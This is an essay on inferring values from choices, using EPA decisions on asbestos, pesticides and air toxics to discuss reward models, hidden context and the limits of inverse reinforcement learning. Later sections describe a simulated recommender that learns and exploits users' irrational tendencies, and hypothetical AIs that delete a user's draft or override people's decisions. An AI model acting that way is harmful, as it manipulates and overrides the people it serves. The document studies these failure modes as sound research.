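The estimate bears on a dispute about whether the EPA weighed costs at all. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), which overturned the ban, the Fifth Circuit wrote that the agency had "basically ignored the cost side" and objected to spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life. But in the probit model a higher cost made a ban significantly less likely, so the agency seems more likely to have weighed costs and accepted a very high price. Van Houtven and Cropper also thought the price too high, since studies of wages in risky jobs implied about $5 million per life.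 Workers accept those risks more or less voluntarily, but Van Houtven and Cropper found it hard to believe that people would pay another $44 million per life because a risk was involuntary.

The true threshold may be even higher. The EPA discounted the costs of the ban but not the cancers, many of which would appear decades later. If every case were 10 years away and discounted at 3% a year, the implied value would rise to $65 million. The agency also assumed that substitutes for asbestos were harmless, although the judges noted that plastic pipe involves vinyl chloride, another carcinogen, and that brakes without asbestos might cause more road deaths. Many people also believe the EPA's methods give the highest plausible risk instead of the most likely one. Correcting for any of these would reduce the number of cancers avoided for the same money. But officials who sincerely thought the substitutes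 were safe did not knowingly choose to pay more per cancer prevented.

Van Houtven and Cropper also tried separating workers' cancers from everyone else's. The implied values were $71 million for workers (interval $13 million to $129 million) and $34 million for others (interval $7 million to $62 million). Products that endangered many workers tended to endanger many consumers too, so the two values are hard to estimate separately from these data.

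### Pesticides and the people who eat the residue

The pesticide decisions covered 245 food-crop uses of 19 chemicals, and the EPA cancelled 96 of those uses between 1975 and 1989. A cancellation could prevent more than cancer, so the model also included evidence of reproductive harm and danger to marine life. Omitting these other harms would have attributed all of the benefit to avoided cancers and overstated the value of avoiding each one.

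For the workers who spray pesticides, known as applicators, the implied value was $51.5 million per cancer case, very close to the asbestos figure. This agreement is weak evidence of consistency because the standard error was $30.2 million, which gives a 95% interval from below zero to about $111 million.

The figure also rests on an assumption about how many people were exposed. The EPA reported lifetime risks per million applicators, and Van Houtven and Cropper had to convert these into cases per year. They assumed a working life of 35 years and 10,000 applicators for every pesticide and crop:

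0.00056 × 1,000,000 × 35 / 10,000 = 1.96

The estimated weight on applicator risk is 1.96, and the weight on cost is 0.043. Dividing the first by the second gives $45.6 million per case in 1986 dollars, or $51.5 million in 1989 dollars. However, *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation* (Cropper, Evans and colleagues, 1992), an earlier study of the same decisions, puts the number of applicators for a given use at between a few dozen and a few thousand. With 1,000 applicators, the same decisions would imply $515 million per case.

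For people who eat pesticide residues on food, the implied value was always below $100,000, and their risk usually had no statistically significant effect on the decisions. The earlier study estimated the value at $60,000. Taken literally, these results imply that the EPA would pay more than 500 times as much to prevent a cancer in a farm worker as in a consumer.

The economists offer several explanations. Applicators face much larger individual risks and are easier to identify, and people often spend more to rescue someone they can identify than to save a statistical life. These explanations concern what the agency valued, but it may also have believed that its risk estimates were too high. The EPA calculated that the fungicide benomyl caused 200 cancers a year through macadamia nuts and another 200 through almonds, assuming that residues stayed at the legal maximum until someone ate the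 nuts. Most residues disappear before that, and the EPA cancelled none of benomyl's 26 food uses. If officials expected only a hundredth of the estimated cancers, $100,000 per estimated case would mean $10 million per expected case. The model cannot show whether the agency cared little about consumers or distrusted its own figures.

A later study, *An analysis of regulatory decisions on food-use pesticides*, examined 2,722 uses that the EPA reviewed under a newer law and found that dietary risks did influence the agency's actions. The low value for consumers may therefore be specific to a particular period and statute.

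The pesticide data also lacked estimates of cancer risk to consumers for 30% of uses, to applicators for 47%, and to the workers who mix and load the chemicals for 69%. Van Houtven and Cropper entered zero for each missing estimate and added a variable to mark it as missing. Cancellation was significantly less likely when the estimate of dietary risk was missing, which they thought might mean that the EPA had to prove a danger before it could act. An AI that read those zeros as "no risk" would misunderstand the EPA's decisions.

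The EPA may not have traded money against lives at every level of risk. Van Houtven and Cropper tested a rival model in which the agency always cancels a pesticide use if any group's risk is above some limit, and weighs costs only below it. The rival model fitted better, but its score on the usual statistical test was 7.80, just short of the 7.82 required to reject the simpler model. The pesticide data therefore do little to settle whether officials put a price on very large risks or refused to.

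### Air pollutants before and after a court ruling

For toxic air pollutants, the EPA usually chose among several levels of control, so Van Houtven and Cropper scored each option as aM + bC plus noise and assumed the agency picked the option with the highest score. Across all 40 sources, from 1975 to 1990, the implied value was $153 million per cancer case, with an interval of $52 million to $253 million.

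But a court had changed the rules partway through. The Clean Air Act told the EPA to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". The agency had been setting limits at the level the best available technology could achieve, and making them stricter only if the cost was not grossly disproportionate. In *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), a case about vinyl chloride, the D.C. Circuit held that the agency must first decide what level of emissions is safe, based only on health. "Safe" did not have to mean free of risk. The EPA could consider cost and technology only afterwards, when deciding how much extra protection to add.

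When Van Houtven and Cropper let the weight on cost change after the ruling, the implied value split in two:

| Period | Weight on a cancer case | Weight on $1 million a year | Implied value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ruling | 21.64 | −1.33 | $16 million | $2 million to $30 million |
| After the ruling | 21.64 | −0.11 | $194 million | $124 million to $264 million |

The weight on a cancer case is fixed in the model, so the jump between the two rows comes entirely from the cost weight, which shrank to about a twelfth of its former size. Individual decisions show the same shift. In 1986 the EPA declined to control arsenic from secondary lead plants at about $70 million per case, but in 1990 it required controls on benzene waste operations at about $179 million per case.

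The best-fitting model had a cut-off at a 1-in-10,000 lifetime cancer risk for the most exposed person. Below it, the implied value was about $15 million both before and after the ruling. Above it, cost no longer had a statistically significant effect on the EPA's decisions after 1987. In an article for Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, the economists described the value above the cut-off as infinite and wrote that the EPA always regulated such sources. But their data contain exceptions, so some costs apparently still mattered. In 1989, for example, the agency declined to require further controls on piles of uranium mill tailings, where the risk was 3 in 10,000. The controls would have cost $16 million a year and avoided 0.044 cases a year, or about $364 million per case.

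Before the ruling, the EPA put a lower value on a life under a law that barred it from weighing costs than under the laws on asbestos and pesticides, which required it to weigh them. Van Houtven and Cropper concluded that a ban on weighing costs is hard to enforce unless someone sues. We cannot tell from the weights whether the agency's values changed in 1987 or only its instructions.

### The same model in AI training

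AI developers use nearly the same equation to learn from human comparisons. When a person chooses between just two outputs, A and B, the exponential choice formula common in value learning, with its reliability parameter β set to 1, becomes

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the estimated reward and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve much like Φ. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If A is "ban", B is "do not ban" and the difference in reward is aM + bC, then only the exact shape of the curve separates it from the asbestos probit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as a binary logit, a standard tool for studying consumers' choices.

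Both curves come from a random utility model, in which a person adds a random error to the value of each option and picks the highest total. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) shows that Gumbel-distributed errors lead to the Bradley–Terry model and normally distributed errors lead to the Thurstone–Mosteller (probit) model. The air pollutant model uses Gumbel errors with more than two options, which gives the general exponential formula, with β absorbed into a and b.

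The main practical difference is that Van Houtven and Cropper's model used a few measured numbers, from which they could calculate a price, while a chatbot's reward model scores text. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes, a reward model is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced by one that outputs a single score. It has no separate weight for a death or a dollar. To find the price it implies, researchers have to vary the deaths and dollars in the text and measure how the score changes, or offer a trained system choices and fit a logit to its answers, as *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) did for willingness to pay.

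Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward. Adding 10 points to every output's reward changes no prediction, because only differences matter. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), even the size of a difference is known only relative to the noise in the comparisons. If raters split 60–40 on a question about safety, they may care little about it, or care a great deal and find it hard to judge. A ratio such as −a/b avoids this problem when the same noise affects both quantities, but the problem remains when comparing raw rewards between an easy question and a hard one.

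### When the noise is a law or a lobby

In the EPA models, u contains everything other than measured risks and costs, including laws, lobbying and officials' doubts about the estimates. In a reward model, the noise includes raters' slips and fatigue, disagreements between raters, and differences in their instructions. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such influences hidden context, meaning information that affects people's choices but is not available to the learner.

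They proved that hidden context does little harm if it adds an independent random amount to each option's value, drawn from the same distribution every time. With enough data, and barring odd distributions, the learner then ranks options by their average value. Without that condition, no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons, even with unlimited data. Standard training ranks options by how often people would choose them over the others, ignoring how strong those preferences are. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns from mostly wealthy students who would rather not read about grants for poor students. It stops mentioning the grants, although the few students who need them lose far more than the others gain.

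The 1987 ruling is hidden context that violates the condition, because it changed the weight on cost. An analyst who did not know about it would have reported $153 million per case, with an interval that excludes the $16 million that fits the earlier decisions. Siththaranjan and colleagues found something similar in chatbot data. Raters had judged half of the comparisons in their dataset by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. A model trained on the harmlessness half scored the harmful reply higher 3.7% of the time, and one trained on the helpfulness half did so 52.4% of the time. A model trained on both did so 25.1% of the time, a rate that matches neither set of instructions.

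A law can also remove decisions from the data. Rothschild (2024) reports that after the Fifth Circuit overturned the asbestos ban, the EPA went decades without trying to use the same statute against a chemical already on the market. An AI trained on those years would find no such bans, and might conclude that the agency valued lives far less than it had in 1989.

Lobbying is easier to study because the EPA keeps public comments on its proposals. Cropper and colleagues recorded who had commented so that they could include lobbying in the pesticide model instead of leaving it in the noise. Resources for the Future's *An analysis of EPA pesticide regulation* reports that comments from environmental groups raised the chance of a ban by 49 percentage points, while comments from growers lowered it by 27 and comments from academics by 19. Yet leaving the comments out of the model did not noticeably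 distort the implied value for applicators, which was $32.1 million without them (standard error $14 million) and $38.8 million with them (standard error $21 million), in 1986 dollars.

Environmental groups commented more often on pesticides that endangered marine life. Once the model of the EPA's decisions included their comments, danger to marine life no longer had a significant effect of its own. The EPA may have cared about marine life and listened to groups that raised the issue, or it may have responded only to the groups. Pesticide manufacturers commented on almost every decision, so there were too few decisions without their comments to measure their influence. Lobbying before a proposal was also mostly unobservable, because the EPA did not have to disclose meetings with interested parties until 1985.

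Hidden influences can also affect several options at once. Local politics affects both levels of control for the same copper smelter, but the air pollutant model treats the errors for the two levels as independent. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) warns that when errors are correlated, a logit model gives wrong predictions about what people would choose from a different set of options.

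Disagreement among raters also causes distortions. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, with normally distributed data, standard training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences that gives less weight to those with the firmest preferences. A rater who nearly always picks the safer option would therefore have less influence than one who wavers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that identifying the mix of preferences among raters requires rankings of three or more options, because choices between pairs cannot reveal it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds that if raters examine some comparisons more closely than others, there may be no single reward function that fits their answers.

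Developers can look for these problems by training models that give each output a range of possible scores instead of one, as Siththaranjan and colleagues did. In one version, the share of variation explained by the visible text was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A drop like that is a sign that something is missing, but it doesn't show whether the missing factor is a law, a lobby or a difference in values.

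Developers can also collect better data by deliberately varying the hidden factors instead of passively gathering choices, as *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends. A developer could ask the same rater about the same pollutant twice, once under a law that forbids weighing costs and once under a law that requires it. Past regulatory decisions can't be varied this way. For example, nobody can rerun the EPA's 1990 decision on benzene without the vinyl chloride ruling.

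## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The estimates of the EPA's implied value of life rest on the assumption that the agency weighed cancers against costs, with random influences on each decision. Someone who assumes the agency chose in a different way can explain the same decisions with different values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot rule out any values.

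### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a person's behaviour using a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases, false beliefs and constraints. The behaviour is a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

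Someone who smokes every day might love smoking and plan well, or might want to quit and keep giving in to temptation. Both pairs are compatible with the smoking. The theorem extends this to every reward function: for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes two lines:

Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.
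Then p(R) = π.

This planner is absurd as a description of a person, but the person's behaviour does not rule it out. Collecting more behaviour would not help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. Inverse reinforcement learning has other, less serious ambiguities, such as the unknown scale of the rewards. An observer can resolve some of these by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments.

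The potential losses are large. An agent's regret is the reward it misses by not following the best policy. Whatever an AI does, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's principle that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further assumption.

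### Three explanations that fit any set of decisions

They also describe three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy perfectly and explain nothing about it. Applied to the EPA's asbestos decisions, they are:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: produces the same decisions whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wanted nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the EPA did, 0 for anything else | It wanted exactly what it did |
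| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the EPA did, 0 for anything else | It got every decision wrong |

An AI that adopted the first pair would have no goal to pursue for the agency. If it adopted the second, it would copy the agency's decisions, including any mistakes, and if it adopted the third, it would avoid doing anything the agency had done. Yet all three pairs are equally good at predicting the ban on transmission components and the refusal to ban packing.

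The greedy pair is close to the economic view that a preference is just a pattern of choices. On that view, the EPA could not have been mistaken about its own values.

### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

When many explanations are possible, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward function by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them.

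In any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair needs only the policy and a few extra instructions. The greedy planner, for instance, is a short loop that finds the largest number in a list. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations of the behaviour.

A realistic planner-reward pair seems to need much more information. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to specify the strength of such effects in every situation. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so a realistic pair has to include answers to questions that the policy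 leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with evidence from psychology but do not prove it.

Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with the negative of that function. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A program that describes one pair of values and decision-making needs only a short addition to describe a different pair that leads to the same behaviour. For example, someone who wants to live and usually acts sensibly is about as simple to describe as someone who wants to die and usually fails.

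This result depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Someone could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct pair and every other pair needs a very long program, so that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Translating between two languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages. The result therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negating a number or finding the largest one take only short programs, and there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

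This is a gap in the proof, but it is little help to an AI developer, who would already need to know the correct pair to design a language that favours it. Even small differences in length can matter. If each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, a ten-bit difference makes one explanation 1,024 times as likely as another. One language could therefore strongly favour the true reward function over its opposite, while another could favour the opposite just as strongly, and the developer could not tell from the behaviour which language to use.

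Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses one pair in half of all situations and another in the rest.

People still work out what others want, and often agree about it. They must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. In one example, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet with a strong hand against a very confident opponent, Bob. If she was judging by the cards, she expected to win and wanted the money. If she was judging by Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and may have wanted to flatter him. An observer could tell which explanation was right by looking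 at how she reached her decision, but only if they already knew which parts of her thinking were about the cards and which were about Bob.

### Two readings of the air pollution decisions

The EPA's rules on toxic air pollutants are a practical example of the same problem. After the 1987 vinyl chloride ruling, the agency's implied value of preventing a cancer rose from $16 million to $194 million. Officials may have come to value lives more, in which case only the reward function changed, or they may have valued lives as before but had to choose under a new constraint, in which case only the planner changed.

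The choices fit both readings. The difference matters when an AI applies what it has learned to another area. If officials had changed their values, the AI should use the higher figure for car safety, which the Clean Air Act does not cover. If only the law had changed, it should use the lower one.

Knowledge of the law favours the second reading. The ruling limited when the EPA could consider costs, so the agency would have accepted higher costs even if its values had not changed. The implied value also hardly changed for sources below the 1-in-10,000 risk level, whereas a general change in officials' values would probably have raised it there too. But the decisions would also fit an explanation based only on values, in which officials had become especially concerned about people at high risk.

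To reject this explanation, the observer has to assume that obeying a court order is not evidence of what an agency values. That is a reasonable normative assumption about officials, but it is less clearly right if the AI is trying to learn the public's values, because Congress wrote the law that the court was interpreting.

### Modelling known biases

One reply to the theorem is to build known psychological biases into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. In its model of hyperbolic discounting, a person divides the value of a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. Such a person may choose $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Naive people do not foresee that they will change their minds, while sophisticated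 people do and try to avoid temptation.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from a person's route around a small map. In one example, the person goes out to eat three times, twice ending up at a doughnut shop and once taking a long detour to a vegetarian café. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their program gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, since the detour looks like an attempt to avoid the doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54% also concluded that the person preferred the café.

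So the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do. This doesn't show that the interpretation is correct, because the diner was imaginary and the human judges relied on their own normative assumptions. The judges were also almost evenly divided.

The method can go badly wrong when the person has a bias that the programmer left out of the model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A model that includes only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and an AI acting on this might delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

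Even with a complete list of biases, we would not know when each one applies. Evans, interviewed in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), described someone who promises to clean the house but goes to a party instead. This could be a failure of self-control, or the person could value living for the moment. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows mathematically that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally reveals too little about their reward function to identify the best policy for them.

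Researchers have since made these models more flexible. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to AI systems, estimating their preferences together with limited planning, a tendency to repeat earlier actions and occasional random lapses. For chatbot training, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the reliability parameter β with the response being judged instead of keeping it fixed. Developers who do this still need some basis for deciding which responses are likely to mislead people.

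### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of listing biases in advance. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. In one version they also assumed that the learner knows the person's goals in some of the tasks, and in the other they assumed that the person is close to optimal.

They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated people, including short-sighted, overconfident and noisy ones, who moved around grids of 14 by 14 squares in search of rewards. Each method had 8,000 examples of behaviour. In the version with known goals, 7,000 of these came with the true rewards. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner would obtain by pursuing the goals that each method had inferred:

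| Method | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is noisy but unbiased | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and goals together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and goals together, without that starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is consistent with the theorem. When the simulated person was optimal, the method without a starting point correctly predicted 72.4% of the person's moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the method that started from an optimal planner. But the goals it inferred yielded only 2.6% of the maximum reward, compared with 88.5% for the other method. A developer who chose between the methods by their predictions would have picked the one that was much worse at inferring what the person wanted.

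Learning the planner also introduced error, because the neural network could only approximate it. When the person planned optimally, a method that used an exact model of optimal planning recovered 98.1% of the reward, while learning the planner from known goals recovered 86.9%. But the method with the exact model recovered only 8.7% when the person chose noisily.

More recently, in *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner, using examples where they knew both the behaviour and the rewards. It came close to the maximum on the same grid tasks. In a robot simulation, it inferred a pick-and-place task from gestures that only reached towards the goal. Robots trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for robots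 trained on the true rewards.

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions and with enough data, their method does as well as the behaviour allows. The proof requires that the new behaviour come from the same source as the training examples and that the rewards be known. The researchers knew the rewards here because they had programmed the tasks.

Nobody has a set of EPA decisions labelled with what the agency valued. A developer could look for decisions where the goal is clear, such as a choice between two equally expensive measures, one of which saves more lives and is no worse in any other way. Mistakes in those cases might reveal biases that also affect harder decisions. But people may have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The vinyl chloride ruling also changed the EPA's planner within a single programme, so a system that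 had learned the planner from earlier decisions would misinterpret later ones.

### What biases can reveal

Biases sometimes make it easier to learn what people want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers merging into traffic. Drivers who planned well ahead merged in the same way whether or not they cared much about speed. Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, while other short-sighted drivers merged normally. The short-sighted drivers' mistakes therefore revealed something about how much they cared about speed.

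This test had four possible reward functions. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead was almost no better than guessing among them, with an average error score of 1.383 compared with 1.386 for guessing. For a driver who planned only three steps ahead, the score was 0.690, about as good as narrowing the four possibilities to two.

Chan and colleagues found similar effects in small, randomly generated problems. Every bias they tested except prospect bias made behaviour more informative, at some strength, than perfect rationality did. People with prospect bias weigh losses differently from gains and become less sensitive as the amounts grow, so this exception is discouraging for anyone studying choices about deadly risks.

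These benefits depend on knowing the bias. A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. But an approximate model of the bias was often good enough. Knowing that a person was short-sighted helped even when the learner was wrong about how short-sighted they were, or used the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

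Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, in tasks with a continuous range of actions, a tiny error in the model of behaviour can cause an almost unlimited error in the inferred rewards. This proof concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the more reassuring results from a set of simulations. But a learner gets no automatic warning when its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function, which may not be the person's own.

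### Modelling attitudes to risk

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people care only about average outcomes. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) lets the planner give extra weight to bad outcomes, for example by averaging over only the worst cases. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 10% chance of a crash, which counts as a loss of 100, and otherwise causes no loss. The average loss is 10, but the average over the worst 20% of cases is 50.

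A driver who judges risks by the worst 20% of outcomes would accept a cost of up to 50 to avoid the manoeuvre, and so would a driver who uses ordinary averages but considers a crash five times as bad. We cannot tell from this choice alone whether the driver has an unusual attitude to risk or an unusual dislike of crashes. Observing choices in several situations can help, because the two drivers would sometimes choose differently.

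Singh and colleagues used a broad family of such rules, called coherent risk measures. Someone following one of these rules considers a set of possible probabilities and plans for the worst average within it. The researchers estimated this set from behaviour, assuming that drivers follow four axioms, one of which is that doubling every cost doubles the perceived risk. They also chose in advance which features of driving could matter, such as the distance to the next car.

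Ten people in a driving simulator tried to stay close behind an erratic car without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car ahead had a 30% chance each of continuing as before, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of each person's driving and predicted another minute. For a very cautious driver, its predictions of the distance between the cars were about 22% better than those of a model that used ordinary averages. For a driver who was neutral about risk, the two models did equally well. The new model also made some poor predictions when the cars were far apart, and the researchers blamed these on fitting the model too closely to limited data.

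The cautious driver behaved as if the car ahead would brake 50% to 85% of the time, although the true figure was 30%. The researchers had not told participants the probabilities, so the driver may have overestimated the chance of braking, a mistake that an AI should correct. Or the driver may have known that braking was less likely and chosen to be careful, which an AI might have reason to respect. The model represents both explanations the same way, and better predictions do not help to separate them.

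Risk regulation raises the same difficulty. An agency that acts on the highest plausible estimate of a cancer risk may believe the estimate, or may doubt it but prefer to be cautious.

### More data, known facts and experiments

Economists have their own version of the theorem for *dynamic discrete choice* models, which describe people making a series of choices with future consequences. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such choices cannot determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount rate all at once. An analyst who knows one of these has a better chance of finding another. For example, if a player serving in a game gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise, the player's choices can reveal what they believe about their chances of winning.

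Beliefs are the natural place to start for the EPA, because the agency published its risk estimates. But officials may not have believed those estimates, as may have happened with benomyl.

People may also still be learning how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve until, on average, they do almost as well as the best fixed strategy. An observer who knows only this can generally work out the person's favourite action in each situation, but not how they rank the others. Knowing only the favourites is not enough to estimate how much money the person would give up to save a life. The observer can learn more by assuming the usual exponential model of choice, but a person who is still learning may not fit that model.

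Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, studied a person who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail. The person sometimes misperceives the result, seeing a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

uμ + v(1 − μ)

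If u is 0.5 and v is 0, options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time seem to a biased person to succeed 40% and 20% of the time. If an unbiased person's options really do succeed 40% and 20% of the time, and both people start with the same beliefs and learn in the same way, they are equally likely to make any given series of choices. No test based only on choices can therefore tell them apart. In simulations, standard prediction methods identified the biased person 50% of the time, no better than chance, even after 800 choices.

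Experiments can do better for some biases, such as confirmation bias, where a person discounts evidence against what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues made a simulated person's favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gave up on it, but a biased one explained the failures away and kept choosing it. About 16 forced failures were enough to separate the two types reliably. This does not work for every bias. For example, some people may overlook some successes but always recognise failures, and forced failures would not expose this bias.

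It would also be unacceptable to treat real people this way. Biechy and colleagues argue that developers should never fabricate outcomes and should run such tests only with consent and when little is at stake. These conditions rule out experiments with real decisions about deadly hazards.

An AI might not always need a single explanation of a person's behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent could take in a new situation, considering every view of the world that fits its past behaviour. A value-learning system could similarly look for actions that are good under every plausible reading of a person's values. It would still need normative assumptions to decide which readings are plausible, because under the anti-greedy reading, everything the person has done went against their values.

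### The danger of learning people's biases

Most of these methods estimate a person's biases in order to find their values. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system can use the same knowledge to exploit people. They simulated a recommender that chose one of 1,000 videos each day and tried to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video had five features related to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five related to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watched the whole video was

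exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video and the user's irrationalities. The user benefited only from a close match to their preferences. The reward was 10 − 100Δ_R², with zero representing whatever else they could have done with the time.

A system that knew everything about the users got them to finish 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average reward of about −2.4. A system that always chose the video closest to their preferences got them to finish only 46%, but their average reward was about +3.

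These numbers illustrate the danger but do not measure it, because Gorman and Armstrong assumed that irrationalities were as influential as preferences and had no value to the user. The changes over time are more informative. A system that initially knew only the users' preferences treated them better than the other systems that tried to maximise viewing. But as it watched users, it also learned their irrationalities, and its recommendations got worse for them. Keeping information about biases from such a system would therefore only delay the harm.

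Gorman and Armstrong conclude that AI systems should learn values directly instead of first learning biases and then working out values from behaviour. This is hard in practice because a system that learns from choices has to assume something about how people make them.

A system with the right values could also cause problems. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI could increase an irrational person's reward by overriding their decisions, unless the reward function gives weight to people making their own choices. Someone with other goals could also use a model of an agency's biases against the agency. For example, if a pesticide manufacturer's AI found that the EPA was less likely to cancel a use when the estimate of dietary risk was missing, the manufacturer would have a reason not to produce one.

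## Deciding whether a difference is an error or a value

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a high price for preventing a death reflects a value or a mistake, so a developer has to look elsewhere: at what people believed about the risk, how they answer a reworded question, what reasons they give, and what the law allowed. When two choices imply different prices for a life, four questions help to sort the difference:

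1. Did the people choosing have the size of the risk wrong? If so, the AI should correct the belief and keep the value behind it.
2. Does the choice change when someone states the same facts in different words? If so, neither answer is good evidence of what the person values.
3. Do the outcomes differ in some feature besides the number of deaths, and do people still defend that feature after seeing how many other lives it costs? If so, the difference is a value.
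4. Did a law, a budget or political pressure produce the difference? If so, the AI should not carry it over to choices where that constraint is absent.

A difference that nobody defends and no constraint explains is probably an error. If the evidence on one of the questions is missing or conflicting, the difference stays undecided. For an agency's decisions, constraints are often the quickest thing to check, because statutes and court rulings are public.

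The procedure itself relies on normative assumptions. One is that wording should not matter, which hardly anyone disputes. Another is that a judgment deserves more respect if people stand by it after seeing its consequences. Someone who thinks that lives should never be traded against each other could reject that second assumption.

The procedure gives little reason to think the difference between the two asbestos decisions reflects a value. Both products cause the same cancers, and one agency decided on both under the same statute. To explain the decisions, a developer would need evidence that officials thought one of the estimates was off by a factor of about 12, or that a lobby intervened over one product. Without such evidence, the difference looks like an error, and an inexpensive one, since the two bans together would have cost less than $1 million.

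### Answers that depend on the question

In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. When they described the options in terms of lives saved, 72% of participants preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options in terms of deaths, only 22% preferred the certain one. An AI that had seen only one version would have drawn a confident conclusion about people's attitudes to risk that the other version contradicts.

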